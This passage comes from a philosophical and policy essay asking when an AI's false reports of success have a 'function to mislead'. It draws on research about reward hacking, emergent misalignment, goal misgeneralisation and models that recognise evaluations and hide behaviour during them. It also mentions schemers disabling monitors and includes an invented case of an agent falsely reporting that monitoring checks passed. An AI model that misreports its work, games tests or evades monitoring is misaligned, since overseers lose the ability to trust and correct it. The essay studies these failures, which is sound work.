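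If we ask what the system would do in its actual circumstances, a blindfolded person's visual system would not correct its states, so on Schroeder's theory those states would stop representing anything. But people can hallucinate in complete darkness, and a hallucination represents something that isn't there. Nanay's theory faces the same problem. In a protected enclosure where people control all the breeding, an animal's behavior might have no effect on its fitness. Its action-guiding states would then have no content. Nanay says that these states make a movement an action, so the animal would be unable to act. Hundertmark rejects this because such animals plainly act.

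The alternative is to ask what the system would do in standard conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because the film isn't part of the standard conditions for dissolving sugar. But the standard conditions for a visual system include healthy eyes connected to it, enough light and a brain that works as it should. Hundertmark argues that "as it should" means "as designed", and that in biology this refers to past selection. If he is right, a theory that appeals to standard conditions depends on history.

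Hundertmark thinks the most promising escape is Piccinini's, which bases functions on what traits of a type do, not on what each individual trait would do. But this requires a way to sort traits into types, which was Nanay's original complaint, and Hundertmark doesn't see how it would avoid counterexamples like Swampman.

The same choice arises for the coding assistant if we say that a false report has the function to mislead whenever it would mislead its reader. Some developers see the test results on their own screens and aren't fooled. If only actual circumstances count, identical reports have this function for some readers but not others. If we choose a standard reader, such as one who can't see the results, we need a reason for that choice. The most obvious reason is that the raters in training couldn't see the results either, but that reason relies on history. Hundertmark's second point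 is weaker for artefacts than for animals, because a company can state the conditions for which it built a product. But this makes functions depend on what the company states, and no company is likely to state conditions in which its product misleads people.

### Copies, students, mergers and edits

The simplest realistic case is a network whose weights were copied from another machine. It behaves like the original although it never went through training. Unlike Swampman, which resembles Davidson by coincidence, the second network has its weights because the first one has them. *Millikan's Historical Kinds* describes copying as the central idea in her account, so on that account the copied network has the functions of the original from the moment it exists. It would be absurd in practice if only the copy that went through training had functions, because companies run their chatbots on many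 machines at once.

In distillation, developers train one network, the student, on text that another network, the teacher, wrote. Suppose the teacher learned to report success falsely because raters believed its reports, and the student learns the habit from thousands of them. The student's reports are copies in Millikan's sense, so they have a function to mislead even though no rater read them. On Shea's theory, it is less clear whether they have this function, because the student's own feedback depended only on matching the teacher. Misleading raters helps explain the student's habit only by explaining the teacher's.

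In a 2025 experiment, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a language model can pick up a habit from text that doesn't display it. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then filtered out anything that wasn't a plain list and trained a student model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from about 12 per cent before the training. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, generally didn't occur when the student and teacher had started from different models.

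The reason for the shared starting point is fairly simple. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the starting weights by a small list of changes, **d**. The teacher's output on any input then differs from the starting model's by about **J d**, where **J** is a table of slopes giving the effect of each weight on each part of the output. The student begins at the same starting weights. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference between its output and the teacher's changes its weights by η **J**ᵀ**J d**, where η sets the size of the step and **J**ᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether the student is moving in the teacher's direction, we can multiply the two changes in each weight and add up the results:

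**d** · (η **J**ᵀ**J d**) = η |**J d**|².

A squared length can't be negative, so a small step never takes the student in the opposite direction from the teacher, whatever the text is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind, but it doesn't show how much of any particular habit the student will acquire.

The preference for owls came from an instruction, so it had no function to mislead that the student could inherit. But suppose a teacher's habit of falsely reporting success spread to a student through lists of numbers. If the teacher's habit had been different, the student's would have been too, so the habit seems to meet Millikan's condition for copying. Yet no report was copied, the student's only feedback was on predicting numbers, and its training data contained nothing about tests or raters. This case seems to me the hardest for historical theories, because the habit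 has a suitable history but that history isn't part of the student's own training.

Developers can also merge two networks by averaging their weights if both come from the same starting model. The closest biological comparison is horizontal gene transfer, in which a bacterium acquires a gene from another bacterium, a virus or its surroundings. Dong and Piccinini argue that a gene for antibiotic resistance has its function in the new bacterium immediately, even without selection there. Hundertmark answers that the gene brings its own history of selection with it. His answer also works for a merged network that keeps a parent's tendency to give false reports. But a gene usually moves as a unit, whereas averaging weights of 0.8 and 0.2 produces 0.5, which neither parent had. If the merged network misleads users in a way that neither parent did, that behaviour has no history of selection, like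 a mutation when it first appears.

A hand edit is the closest thing to a swamp case inside a trained network. Suppose an engineer changes some weights to make the assistant's answers shorter, and the assistant starts falsely reporting that every test has passed. On historical theories, the false reports are an accident and have no function. If the engineer had wanted users to believe them, her intention could give them a function on Artiga and Paternotte's account, which accepts intentions as a source of functions. Accidental false reports could also acquire a function later, for example if the company noticed that reassured customers renewed their contracts and kept the edit for that reason.

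Training can also produce two networks with identical weights and different histories, because gradient descent depends on the scores and not on the reasons for them. Suppose two companies start from the same model and make the same random choices in training, and each report happens to get the same score at both. At the first company, raters give high scores to false reports because they believe them. At the second, raters know which reports are false, but their guidelines require them to reward a confident tone. The resulting networks are identical, but only the first company's false reports became common by misleading people.

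Copies of the same model can also acquire different histories. Two companies might download a model whose false reports began as an accident. One keeps it and drops competing models because customers like being told that everything works, and the other keeps it because it is cheap. In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) still holds that functions require a population, and models competing for a place in a product seem to meet that requirement. So the first company's copies could acquire a function to mislead customers, while the second company's would not.

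The table shows whether false reports have the function of misleading in each case, assuming that the original network acquired this function in RL. The answers are inferences from the theories, since most of these philosophers were writing about animals and people.

| Case | Millikan (copying) | Garson (lasting or reproducing better than rivals) | Shea (learning from feedback) | Theories without history |
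|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights copied to another machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Same verdict as for the original |
| Student trained on the teacher's false reports | Yes | Yes, if the student's reports continue the teacher's | Arguable, since its own feedback rewarded matching | Depends on what the student does now |
| Student that learned the habit from lists of numbers | Probably, if a habit can be copied this way | Doubtful | Doubtful | Depends on what the student does now |
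| Merged network | Yes for a parent's habit, no for a new one | Same as Millikan | Same as Millikan | Depends on what the merged network does now |
| Accidental edit by hand | No | Not until it outlasts alternatives by misleading people | Not until feedback or continued use sustains it | Depends on what the edited network does now |
| Same weights, but raters knew the reports were false | No | No | No | Same verdict as for the original |

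### The cost on each side

Anyone who accepts a historical theory must accept that, as in the last row of the table, two chatbots could give the same answer to every question even though only one deceives its users in the functional sense. We accept something similar with banknotes, since a perfect forgery is still a forgery. But developers who believe a false report are equally misinformed whichever chatbot wrote it, and someone who only wants to know whether to rely on a chatbot doesn't need the distinction.

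The difference does matter to someone who wants to prevent the false reports, even though the networks are identical. At the first company, telling raters which programs are broken would remove the reward for claiming that those programs work. At the second, the raters already know which programs are broken, so the company would have to change its guidelines instead.

Anyone who leaves history out has to explain why one present effect of an output is its function and the others are side effects. For example, a false report of success reassures the developer, ends the conversation early, saves computing time and leaves a fault in the program. Nanay picks out the function by fitness, which a network doesn't have. Dong and Piccinini pick it out by the users' goals, so a report can't have the function of misleading its own user unless being misled serves that user's goals. This requirement would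 exclude many of the cases people worry about.

Demski's structural test could allow such a function, but it may not identify a unique one. "Built to convince the reader" and "built to sound finished" can predict the same reports. An experiment on the finished model would sometimes help. If the assistant admits failures to developers who can see the test results and hides them from those who can't, "built to convince the reader" predicts its behaviour better. If it gives everyone the same confident report, the experiment favours neither description, and the only evidence that could decide between them may be how raters scored earlier reports.

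## When deployment differs from training

Raters' scores can show what purpose a model's earlier reports had in the setting where the raters worked. After release, some users know far more than the raters did, and some set tasks that no rater scored. An output may then lack the effect that led training to favour similar outputs. The model may also behave in ways that training neither rewarded nor discouraged.

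A habit that produces true reports in training can produce false ones in deployment. Suppose a coding assistant learned to report success whenever the test program's last line was "OK", and in training this line appeared only when every test had passed. A customer's test program prints "OK" after every run, so the assistant tells the customer that failed tests have passed. If training favoured such reports for being accurate, this one is an error. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Fred Dretske's theory allows for such errors because a state has to be a reliable sign only while learning is giving it its function. In one of his examples, a ringing doorbell is a reliable sign that somebody is at the door until people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels ring them.

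### Hurried raters and other readers

Reports that spread by misleading people are harder to judge. One example is the assistant discussed earlier, whose confident false reports became common because raters believed them. If those reports have a function to mislead, then on Millikan's theory its Normal conditions are the ones that explain how earlier reports performed it. Here, the raters couldn't see the test results, had only a few minutes, and took confident wording as a sign of sound work.

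A Normal condition can be rare. Few sperm reach an egg, but having an egg within reach is still a Normal condition for sperm to perform their function. Likewise, even if the raters caught most false reports, the Normal conditions would still be those in which they missed one.

It is hard to say how detailed these conditions should be. A frog gains nothing from an infected fly, or from a fly next to a hungry crow, so critics of Millikan have asked why the frog's state doesn't mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". We could likewise keep adding details about an AI system's training, such as that the raters were tired or had small screens, until no new reader met the conditions. It seems sensible to count only the conditions needed to explain most past successes.

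Those conditions needn't include any effect on the weights. A mule's heart has the function of pumping blood and performs it, although mules are almost always sterile and the heart won't influence later hearts. So a report can perform its function on a customer even if the customer's reaction is never used in training.

If an experienced engineer reads the code before the assistant's false report, she sees the error and is not deceived. The report fails to perform its function, as a firefly's flash does when the male flies on. If she is busy and trusts the report, it performs its function despite her expertise.

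The next reader is a program that releases software when it receives a report that the tests pass. It accepts the false report and releases faulty code. The program is in a misinformative state if any record that doesn't match the facts counts as one. But raters believed such reports because they sounded confident, whereas this program only looks for the word "pass" and would have accepted a hesitant report too. A strict follower of Millikan could therefore say that the report had the right effect by accident. If the reader is instead a language model that gives weight to a confident tone, as people do, the Normal conditions are largely in place and the report performs its function.

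A model's developer may ask it for fifty false reports of success to test whether another system can spot them. One of them might match, word for word, a report that fooled a rater in training, but it has no function to mislead in that setting because the developer's request produced it. If the developer instead gives the model a broken program to see whether it will admit the failure, the habit it learned in training may produce a false report. That report does have the function of misleading, but it fails to mislead the developer, who already knows the program is broken.

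These verdicts follow from a rule with two steps:

1. Find out what produced the output. If the habit that training favoured produced it, in the kind of situation that prompted the habit in training, the output has the habit's function. If something else produced it, the output doesn't get that function, however similar the words are.
2. If the output has the function, check whether the reader came to believe something false in roughly the way the raters did. If so, the output performs its function. Otherwise, it misfires.

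One could object that the function is only to mislead raters, so that misleading a customer is a side effect. Krstić's example of the hog-nosed snake is a good reply. The snake plays dead when an animal threatens it, without checking what that animal eats, and on Krstić's view it also deceives animals that would never have eaten it. If the assistant writes the same false report for everyone who asks about failed tests, customers are in the position of those animals.

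The reply is weaker if the model treats some readers differently from others. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to encourage harmful choices only in the few users who would reward it. If the coding assistant gave false reports only to people who seemed unable to check them, the habit's function would be to mislead such people. An engineer who received a false report would have triggered the habit by mistake, perhaps by writing like a beginner.

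### Weights that no longer change

Godfrey-Smith's modern history theory (1994), which ties functions to recent selection, raises a different problem. Schwartz (1999) quotes the full definition in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*. Roughly, a trait has the function of doing F if it belongs to a family whose members copy some property from one another, and it exists now partly because earlier members succeeded under recent selection by doing F through that property. The definition also requires the members to be parts of "biologically real systems", so anyone applying it to a neural network has to drop that clause.

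Developers usually release a model with fixed weights. Suppose the assistant's training ended three years ago and customers still use it. Nothing since then has favoured false reports over accurate ones within the network. If "recent" means the last year or two, the reports have lost their function to mislead, although the network is the same and readers believe its reports as often as before. By that reasoning, the parts of wheat seeds in a frozen vault would gradually lose their functions, which seems wrong.

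Paul Griffiths's version of the theory avoids this result. He counts selection as recent if it happened within the time a useless trait would take to start degenerating, given how often mutations occur. Nothing in a network can degenerate while its weights are fixed, so by this measure the last round of training probably remains recent until the weights change.

Godfrey-Smith concedes that traits may persist through inertia, in which case many claims about their functions would be false. A fixed network is an extreme case, since its habits persist whatever their effects. Schwartz proposes a different test, continuing usefulness. Selection must have favoured the trait for doing F at some time, and doing F must recently have contributed importantly to survival and reproduction, even if the trait has had no recent rivals.

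A model's closest equivalent to survival is being kept in service. If customers renew their contracts because they believe its false reports, misleading people still helps the model survive, and the reports keep that function. If only experts use the model and none of them believes the reports, the false reporting becomes vestigial, like the eyes of naked mole rats.

The requirement of recent selection matters more in practice during training, when one stage follows another. A second round of training might keep the false reports for a different reason from the first. Schwartz describes a parallel in birds. A mutation could produce feathers that are worse for both flight and warmth. If the birds that have them die of cold before they try to fly, selection preserves the better feathers for their warmth, not for flight. Similarly, raters in the second round might know which reports are false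 and still reward them for being short. On the modern history theory, the reports would then have the function of being short and would no longer have the function to mislead, which someone who looked only at the first round would miss.

### The agent that ran past the coin

So far, the assistant has kept its old habit and only the reader has changed. But training may not determine what the habit is. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left of each level and avoids enemies and obstacles on the way to a coin. The agent earned 10 points for touching the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

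The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its abilities in the new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded.

*CoinRun* (2023) describes a later test on levels with the coin elsewhere, in which an agent trained in this way got the coin 59.13 per cent of the time, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava. A score near 60 per cent doesn't by itself show partial success at finding coins, because an agent that isn't looking for them will often hit one on the way.

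Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did far better when the coin was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find a coin anywhere.

Other games gave similar results. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it was following colour rather than shape. In training, following either one led to the yellow line. In another game, the agent earned points by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent often gathered every key before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys earned it no points.

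By Sober's test, training selected for getting the coin, because running to the end would have earned no points if the researchers had removed the coin. Training also selected for running right, but only as a means of getting the coin. In the new levels, the agent still runs right but doesn't get the coin, so its run misfires even though it is doing the only thing it learned to do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, which the philosopher Paul Pietroski invented in 1992 as an objection to Millikan. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation lets some of them see red, which they enjoy. Every morning, these kimu climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise, and so they avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps them away from the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's state means something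 like "fewer snorf this way", and she accepts that result. Pietroski finds it absurd, since a kimu may never have seen a snorf. These kimu would eagerly approach a red flag even if it were planted among snorf.

By Millikan's reasoning, some state in the CoinRun agent might mean "coin this way", which is false when the coin is behind it. On a theory closer to Neander's, the state might mean "the far end is this way", which is true. But the philosophers can agree that the kimu will go to the flag and the agent will run right. Training favoured certain effects, but what the system does elsewhere depends on the mechanism that training kept. To predict the agent's behaviour in new levels, we have to know that mechanism, and we can't identify it from the training scores alone because they fit both a mechanism that seeks coins and one that runs right.

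### The same behaviour from different motives

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris made a related argument about future AI systems in a 2025 post that introduced the behavioral selection model. They ask which patterns of thinking inside a system would, through the actions they cause in training, lead training to keep them. In a follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, one of the authors lists three kinds of pattern that could do equally well:

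- A fitness-seeker wants a high score, or wants to influence what the system does after release, for its own sake.
- A schemer has some other long-term goal and aims for high scores because being deployed would give it power to pursue that goal.
- A kludge is a collection of habits that happened to score well in training, such as writing the expected test results into the code or flattering the user.

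The same behaviour scores best in training for all three patterns, so if it includes false reports of success, all three would produce them. The reports would have the same function in each case, because they spread through the same effects on the same raters. After release, the three could act very differently. The follow-up suggests that a schemer might try to disable the systems that monitor it, while a kludge is unlikely to carry out a strategy that training never called for.

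This is an argument about what could happen, not an experiment, and it assumes that one behaviour scores best. The follow-up also says that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main influence on a system's motives, and that AI systems may come to influence one another's motives through something like culture. But whether or not these predictions hold, even a perfect record of which reports scored well could leave several mechanisms possible, as in CoinRun.

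### Narrow training and broad effects

Training on one kind of task can also change how a language model behaves on others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without mentioning them. On questions unrelated to code, the models then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the system. A control model learned from the same flawed code, but in its examples the user asked for the flaws for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. It didn't show the broad change in the standard tests.

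Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked again at models that seemed unaffected. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user said he was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when he said he was bored on a fishing trip. The table shows this result and others from the paper.

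| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers when the prompt resembles the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes, one fifth with poisoned fish (GPT-4o) | 0% | 8.7%, for the fishing trip |
| One fifth flawed code, the rest ordinary chat (GPT-4o) | under 0.4% | 22.3%, with the answer laid out as code |
| Flawed code, then 10,000 examples of good chat (GPT-4o) | near 0% | 0.41%, with the answer laid out as code |
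| Flawed code requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | near 0% | 7.1%, when the user mentions preparing a class |

The experiments were small and artificial, and the last effect hardly appeared in GPT-4o, but the experiments show that a model's behaviour can depend on features of the setting that nobody chose as a signal. A company that tested the recipe model only with ordinary questions would have found nothing wrong.

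The effects of narrow fine-tuning also depend on what the model was like beforehand. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning and could use it to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards.

The effect also seems less stable than early reports suggested. In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of this apparent recovery depended on the length of the responses. When the lengths were made comparable, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. This makes it risky to infer a lasting change of character from a few bad answers.

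A selected-effects theorist would treat the false answers about facts differently from the false reports of success. The fine-tuning data contained flawed code but no false statements about history or medicine. No earlier answer of that kind was selected for misleading anyone, so these answers have no function to mislead, at least on the evidence of this training. They may still mislead whoever asks, but as a side effect of whatever mechanism the fine-tuning strengthened, just as the thump is a side effect of the heart's pumping.

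### Permission to cheat

Training that selects the same behaviour can have different wider effects depending on how that behaviour is described to the model. In a 2025 Anthropic study, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning on coding tasks that a model could pass by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. The models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers repeated the training with an instruction that described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but the other misbehaviour no longer followed.

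Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, obtained the same result with Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose weights are public. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that a correct solution would fail. The model could pass by stopping the program before the tests ran or by writing in the answers the tests expected, and its instructions hinted at both. By the end of training, models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Their average scores on ten measures of misalignment ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across five training runs, well above those of models that never learned to cheat. With the added line "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the cheating models scored about the same as the honest ones.

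In both versions, the checking program gave points for passing the tests, so training favoured cheating for the same effect. The training histories differ slightly, because the instruction can change what a model tries and how soon it starts to cheat. A historical theorist could also say that permission was one of the Normal conditions for cheating in the second version. That would be a reason to record a training run's instructions along with its scores. But no one could have predicted from this that permission would stop the misbehaviour from spreading.

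Other results make the effect of permission less certain. Jose and Stastny mention a replication by Satvik Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute that found no measurable benefit from such instructions in the models they tested. Dubiński and colleagues found that models fine-tuned with a similar instruction could look well behaved until a prompt resembled that instruction. In one case, a model gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time when the prompt repeated the instruction exactly.

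Jose and Stastny also tried giving the same permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents describing reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses in tests, then ran the reinforcement learning without the added line. The model spoke well of reward hacking, even when someone argued against it. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on misalignment, worse than in any of the runs without the documents. So the model's stated attitude to cheating was a poor predictor of how learning to cheat would affect its other behavior. The researchers tested one model in one set of tasks, and think more documents or better ones might have worked.

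One of their ten measures was whether the model deceived its user without being asked to. The models trained on the documents scored higher on it than the other cheating models, although no user had taken part in the reinforcement learning and no answer had earned points by misleading one. If these lies have the function of misleading, they must get it from the cheating, which made the checking program record false successes. That requires a single mechanism behind both the cheating and the lies, such as a general tendency to claim credit for work not done. We can't tell from the training scores whether such a mechanism exists, because the program scored only code.

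## Using training history to judge a case

Laws against fraud usually require proof that somebody meant to deceive. Intent is hard to prove for an AI system while people disagree about whether such systems have intentions. Lawmakers could instead base a rule on whether the system's output had the function of misleading the people who oversee it. A regulator would then need evidence about training, and most of that evidence belongs to the developer.

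### What the current rules require

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act forbids companies to sell or use an AI system that deploys "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the distortion causes somebody significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The EU AI Act's *Chapter II* still had this wording in August 2026, after that summer's amendments.

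The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025) treat "purposefully manipulative" techniques and "deceptive" techniques as separate categories, so on the Commission's reading deception need not be purposeful. Although "purposefully" seems to call for an intention, manipulative techniques need only be ones that "are designed or objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. The Commission doesn't explain how a technique can aim at something if nobody designed it to. A selected-effects function would be one explanation.

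The word "effect" broadens the ban further. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, lawmakers added it so that the ban would also cover distortion that nobody intended. The Commission accordingly says that intent is not required. Its examples come close to the subject of teleosemantics. A system may learn to manipulate because its training data contain many instances of manipulation, or because manipulation can "game" human feedback. It may also learn to deceive because deceiving improves its performance at the task its developers set.

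The Commission contrasts these systems with ones that "incidentally" present false information, such as a chatbot that invents a fact. Such a system may not count as using deceptive techniques, particularly if its provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. This distinction resembles the one between a function and a by-product. But the Commission gives no test for what is incidental, and the precautions can't serve as one, because warning users doesn't change why a model produces falsehoods.

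The Act does little for developers whose own systems mislead them, because it doesn't apply to research, development or most testing before a system goes on the market (Privacy World, *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, 2025).

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, directly covers this situation as one kind of "critical safety incident". A California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill describes the incident as a model using deceptive techniques against its developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring", except in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. The law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), adds that the model must do this in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers must report these incidents within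 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, but the law does not prohibit them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation.

The phrase "to subvert" can mean that the model intended to weaken the monitoring, that its technique had the function of weakening it, or only that the monitoring became weaker as a result. A developer deciding whether to file a report needs to know which meaning applies.

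### The elements and the evidence

Suppose a rule covered any AI output that has the function of misleading an overseer and succeeds in doing so. A regulator would have to prove that:

1. the output gave the overseer a false belief;
2. a habit from training produced the output, not an instruction in the prompt;
3. the habit became more common in a stage of training that counts as selection;
4. it did so at least partly because earlier outputs of the same kind misled whoever scored them;
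5. the overseer was misled in roughly the way the raters were.

The system's ordinary logs and the overseer's testimony may be enough to establish the false belief. Anyone who can run the finished model can look for the habit by giving it similar tasks. Establishing the remaining elements requires records from training.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who usually has it | If nobody kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
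| Reward records, including raters' instructions and any scoring models | Whether false outputs scored better than honest ones, and which part of the score favoured them | The developer, though a contractor may have the raters' instructions and choices | A saved scoring model can score new outputs, but the human choices are lost |
| Saved versions of the model | When the habit appeared and how quickly it spread | The developer | Investigators see only the final habit and can't tell which stage produced it |
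| Samples of outputs from training | What the raters or scoring programs received | The developer | A saved version can write similar outputs, but these aren't the ones that earned the scores |
| Re-scoring by raters who know the truth | Whether the higher scores depended on false beliefs | Anyone with the samples and the facts of each task | Without the original task files, nobody can tell the new raters the truth |
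| Comparison training runs | Whether the habit would have spread if raters had known the truth | The developer, or someone with its code, data and computing power | An approximate rerun may differ from the original for other reasons |

The reward records have to be fairly detailed. OpenAI's account of how it updates ChatGPT mentions reward signals "from a variety of sources" (quoted in Willison 2025, a post about the update that flattered users). If a developer keeps only the total score for each answer, an investigator may see that false reports scored well but not whether human raters or an automatic check favoured them.

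Developers can sometimes trace a model's habit to its source. OpenAI's 2026 post *Where the goblins came from* describes models that kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI found a reward signal that favoured these words, removed it and filtered the words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor. Goblins are also an easy case because a program can count the word, whereas counting false reports requires someone to know what really happened each time.

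### An invented case

An AI company uses one of its agents to look after the software that records what its other AI systems do. Every night the agent has to check the recordings for gaps and send an engineer a one-line report. For 21 nights it reports, "Recordings checked, no gaps." On 19 of those nights the checking program crashed before it finished. The engineer then discovers that nine days of recordings are missing.

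The agent's activity log shows the crashes, and the engineer says she believed the reports, so the false belief is easy to prove.

To find out whether a habit produced the reports, investigators read the agent's prompt, which contains only an instruction to check the recordings and report in one line. They then give the same model 200 other maintenance tasks in which a check crashes. In 140 of them, the model reports that the check succeeded. Asking for longer reports makes little difference.

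The company kept several versions of the model. On the same 200 tasks, the pre-trained version claims success 12 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned version 14 per cent. Three versions saved during reinforcement learning do so 25, 48 and 70 per cent of the time. Nearly all the increase therefore came during reinforcement learning, when training favoured higher-scoring answers over others.

Next, the investigators need to know why the false reports scored well. From the samples kept from this stage, they draw 400 reports that falsely claimed success and 400 that admitted a crash. The original raters, who saw only the reports, approved 70 per cent of the false ones and 45 per cent of the honest ones. With samples of this size, the standard error of the difference is

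√(0.70 × 0.30/400 + 0.45 × 0.55/400) ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4 percentage points. A gap of 25 points is more than seven times as large, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The investigators then give the same reports to new raters, along with the outcome of each check. These raters approve 10 per cent of the false reports and 60 per cent of the honest ones. Once raters know the truth, the false reports lose their advantage.

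This still concerns only scores, so the company repeats the reinforcement learning six times. In three runs the raters see only the reports, as before, and the trained models make false claims 66, 70 and 75 per cent of the time. In the other three the raters also see the outcomes, and the models make false claims 8, 11 and 15 per cent of the time. The results vary within each group, so one run of each kind would be weaker evidence, but the groups are far apart. If the models in the second group had still made false claims 50 per cent of the time, misleading the raters would explain only part of the habit, and the rule would need a threshold for how large a part is enough.

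Like the original raters, the engineer saw a short, confident report and had no crash log in front of her. The investigators can conclude that the reports had the function of misleading their reader, and that they did mislead her, without deciding whether the agent wanted to hide anything. This conclusion holds even though the company wanted accurate reports.

But this doesn't show that the agent deceived the engineer "to subvert" monitoring, even if we take that phrase to describe a function. The habit spread because it made raters believe that work was finished, and some of that work may have concerned printers or payroll rather than monitoring. The gap in the monitoring was a by-product, although it matters most to the company.

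### When the test gives the wrong answer

Suppose instead that an employee broke the recording software and told the agent to report no gaps. The engineer is just as misled, but an instruction produced the report, so the system does not meet the second element. One could argue, using Millikan's derived functions, that training gave the model the function of doing what users ask, and that this report therefore has the function of misleading the engineer. That would make the output deceptive, but it would not be evidence of a fault in training. The employee is the obvious person to hold responsible, and ordinary evidence of his intentions is enough. The Commission's guidelines also cover such cases without a theory of function, since they expect users not to misuse a system and providers to guard against foreseeable misuse.

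Imitation is a harder case. Many real maintenance logs contain the phrase "checked, no gaps" because their writers typed it out of habit. A model could learn the phrase from these logs in pre-training, and its saved versions would then show a 70 per cent rate of false claims before anyone had scored an answer. No rater's false belief would help to explain those claims, so they would fail the functional test. Yet the Commission's guidelines explicitly include systems that learn manipulative techniques from their data. A functional rule would be narrower than the European rule here, and an overseer who has lost nine days of recordings may reasonably prefer the European one.

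One of the Commission's examples is hard to classify. It describes a system that learns to recognise an evaluation, stops its undesired behaviour until the evaluation ends, and then resumes it. The Commission cites a collection of anecdotes about digital evolution by Joel Lehman and colleagues. In one, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and deleted any that were faster than their parents. The programs evolved to recognise the test and to stop copying while it lasted. This is a very clear case of a function to mislead, if a test that records something false counts as misled, because the mutants survived only when the test recorded them as no faster than their parents.

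A language model might also acquire the same pattern if raters penalised some behaviour whenever they saw it and the model learned to avoid it only in settings that looked like training. Each answer that avoided the behaviour would have earned its score by doing so, and raters might have given it the same score even if they had known about the behaviour elsewhere. The model would then mislead its evaluators as a by-product, at least until the company chose this version over others because it had passed the evaluation.

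A capable agent might also work out that a lie would help it, even if no similar lie had earned a reward. On a selected-effects view, this first lie has no function to mislead unless it inherits one from a more general habit. If the agent's reasoning shows that it planned the lie, a rule based on intention works much better here.

As with the two companies whose training produced identical weights, the functional rule could count against one developer but not another whose model misleads engineers just as often.

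### When the test gives no answer

Several organisations often contribute to training a model. The company in the invented case might have downloaded a model that another company trained, paid a contractor to rate its answers, and done only a little fine-tuning itself. The contractor has the raters' instructions and the first company has the earlier versions of the model, but either may have deleted its records or be in a country where the regulator has no power. Without this evidence, investigators could still show that the finished model has the habit, but not why it does.

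Who should lose in that case depends on the burden of proof. If the regulator must prove the function, developers have a reason to delete their samples. If the law presumes a function to mislead whenever records are missing, a small firm is held responsible for gaps in records that it never had. It might be fairer to require whoever carries out a stage of training to keep the records of that stage, and to apply the presumption only to that party. This would take storage space and would not help with existing models.

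Even with complete records, the fourth element can't be tested on outputs if nobody knows whether they are accurate. Raters can be told whether a check crashed, but there may be no correct answer to give them for advice about a ten-year investment or a summary of research that nobody has repeated.

The functional test is also slow. Repeating six training runs could easily take longer than the 15 days SB 53 allows for a report. If the existence of an incident depended on the results, it would also be unclear when the developer had discovered it. A reporting rule therefore needs something people can observe quickly, such as a false statement that disabled a control. The test makes more sense later, when a regulator is setting penalties or a developer is deciding what to change in training.

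### Reading motives from reasoning

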